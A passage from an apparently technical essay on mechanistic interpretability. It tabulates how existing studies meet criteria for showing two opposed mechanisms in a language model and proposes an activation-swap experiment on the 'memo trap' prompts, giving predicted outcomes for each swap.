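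However, the three mechanisms usually favour the same item on ordinary prompts, and the swap creates the disagreement. Without a swap, they come closest to conflicting in the middle of a long list, where the positional signal spreads to wrong items while the other two mechanisms favour the right one.

### The studies against the conditions

In the table, "partly" means a study provides relevant evidence but has a gap described above. "Untested" does not mean the model would fail. Most of these researchers wanted to locate or control a behaviour, which requires less than showing a literal conflict. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which studies conflicting meanings in computer code, repeats the warning that patching shows a causal contribution in a particular set-up but not the model's whole algorithm.

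| Study | Separate variables | Both active and opposed | Either can change the answer | Holds for new inputs | Beats a single process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | untested | partly | yes | capitals only | untested |
| Ortu and colleagues, Campregher and colleagues | no, "factual" heads read the prompt's answer | partly | partly | partly | untested |
| Farahani and colleagues | untested | partly | untested | yes | untested |
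| Wang and colleagues | partly | partly | partly | untested | untested |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | untested | from behaviour only | untested | partly | untested |
| Zeng | partly | partly | untested | untested | untested |
| Zeng and colleagues | untested | untested | changed together | yes | untested |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | yes | not usually | yes | yes | yes |

The only study here that compares its model with a simpler alternative examines mechanisms that normally agree, so the studies of mechanisms that actually disagree lack this comparison.

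### A decisive experiment on the memo trap

The memo trap allows the same kind of comparison, using four kinds of prompt. P and Q have the same illustrative strengths as in the earlier examples, and R and S are new.

| Prompt | Saying | Instruction | $(A, B)$ | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | very famous | moderately firm | (3, 2) | familiar |
| Q | slightly familiar | so feeble that it has almost no effect | (1, 0) | familiar |
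| R | fairly famous | very firm | (2, 3) | instructed |
| S | unfamiliar | mild | (0, 1) | instructed |

Each prompt should have its own familiar ending and its own instructed word, so that researchers can tell when a swap copies a word and not just a strength. They should also score each option with a full stop after it, as McKenzie and colleagues propose.

To choose suitable prompts, researchers can check that the model follows the instruction when an ordinary prompt combines Q's saying with P's instruction, and that it gives the familiar ending when a prompt combines R's saying with S's instruction. A network with two strengths should behave the same way after the corresponding swaps. Researchers can also compare the natural activations from these combined prompts with the activations changed by the swaps.

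The experiment would swap the states along the directions for $A$ and $B$ at the last token before the answer, such as "grow", because both influences have to reach that position. Researchers could look for these directions in every layer with distributed alignment search, again testing them on new prompts and giving the single-process alternative a subspace of the same size.

The next table gives the predicted answers, using the base prompt's two words. The margin column assumes that the copied state carries the whole decision, and the last column assumes that it carries no relevant information.

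| Swap | Comparison of two strengths | Gate | Margin only | Irrelevant state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ from Q into P | instructed | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| $A$ and $B$ from Q into P | familiar | familiar | familiar | familiar |
| $B$ from S into R | familiar | instructed | instructed | instructed |
| $B$ from S into P | familiar | familiar | instructed | familiar |
| $A$ from S into P | instructed | neither | instructed | familiar |

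The first and third swaps are the main tests of a conflict, because only the comparison of two strengths predicts a change. The first, used in the earlier examples, gives $(1, 2)$. In the third, R keeps its $A$ but receives S's weak $B$, which gives $(2, 1)$.

The second swap tests whether copying $A$ from Q produces the instructed word only because it damages the network. If so, copying $B$ as well would change the network further, and we would have no reason to expect the familiar ending to return. If there are two strengths, it should return, because $(1, 0)$ favours the familiar ending again.

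The last two swaps distinguish the remaining explanations. A margin-only network gives the instructed word when it receives S's state, whichever strength the researcher meant to copy. In the gate design, replacing P's $A$ with zero makes the network give neither answer, as before.

With 400 pairs of prompts for each swap, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points if the pairs are independent. Researchers can also reverse the first test by copying $B$ from P into Q, which should produce Q's instructed word. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar two-way design for pictures that conflict with prior knowledge, such as one of a blue strawberry.

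If the first and third swaps succeed, researchers should repeat the first by copying the full outputs of the heads that write $A$, rather than only the learned direction. This rules out a network that computes only a margin and holds a copy of $A$ it doesn't use. They should also trace where $B$ comes from. They could look at the full stop after the instruction, because *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that OLMo 1B models seem to form a complete representation of the instruction there.

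If the first and third swaps fail in every layer, the search may have missed the two strengths. But if the fourth swap produced the instructed answer, that would be positive evidence for a single decision variable.
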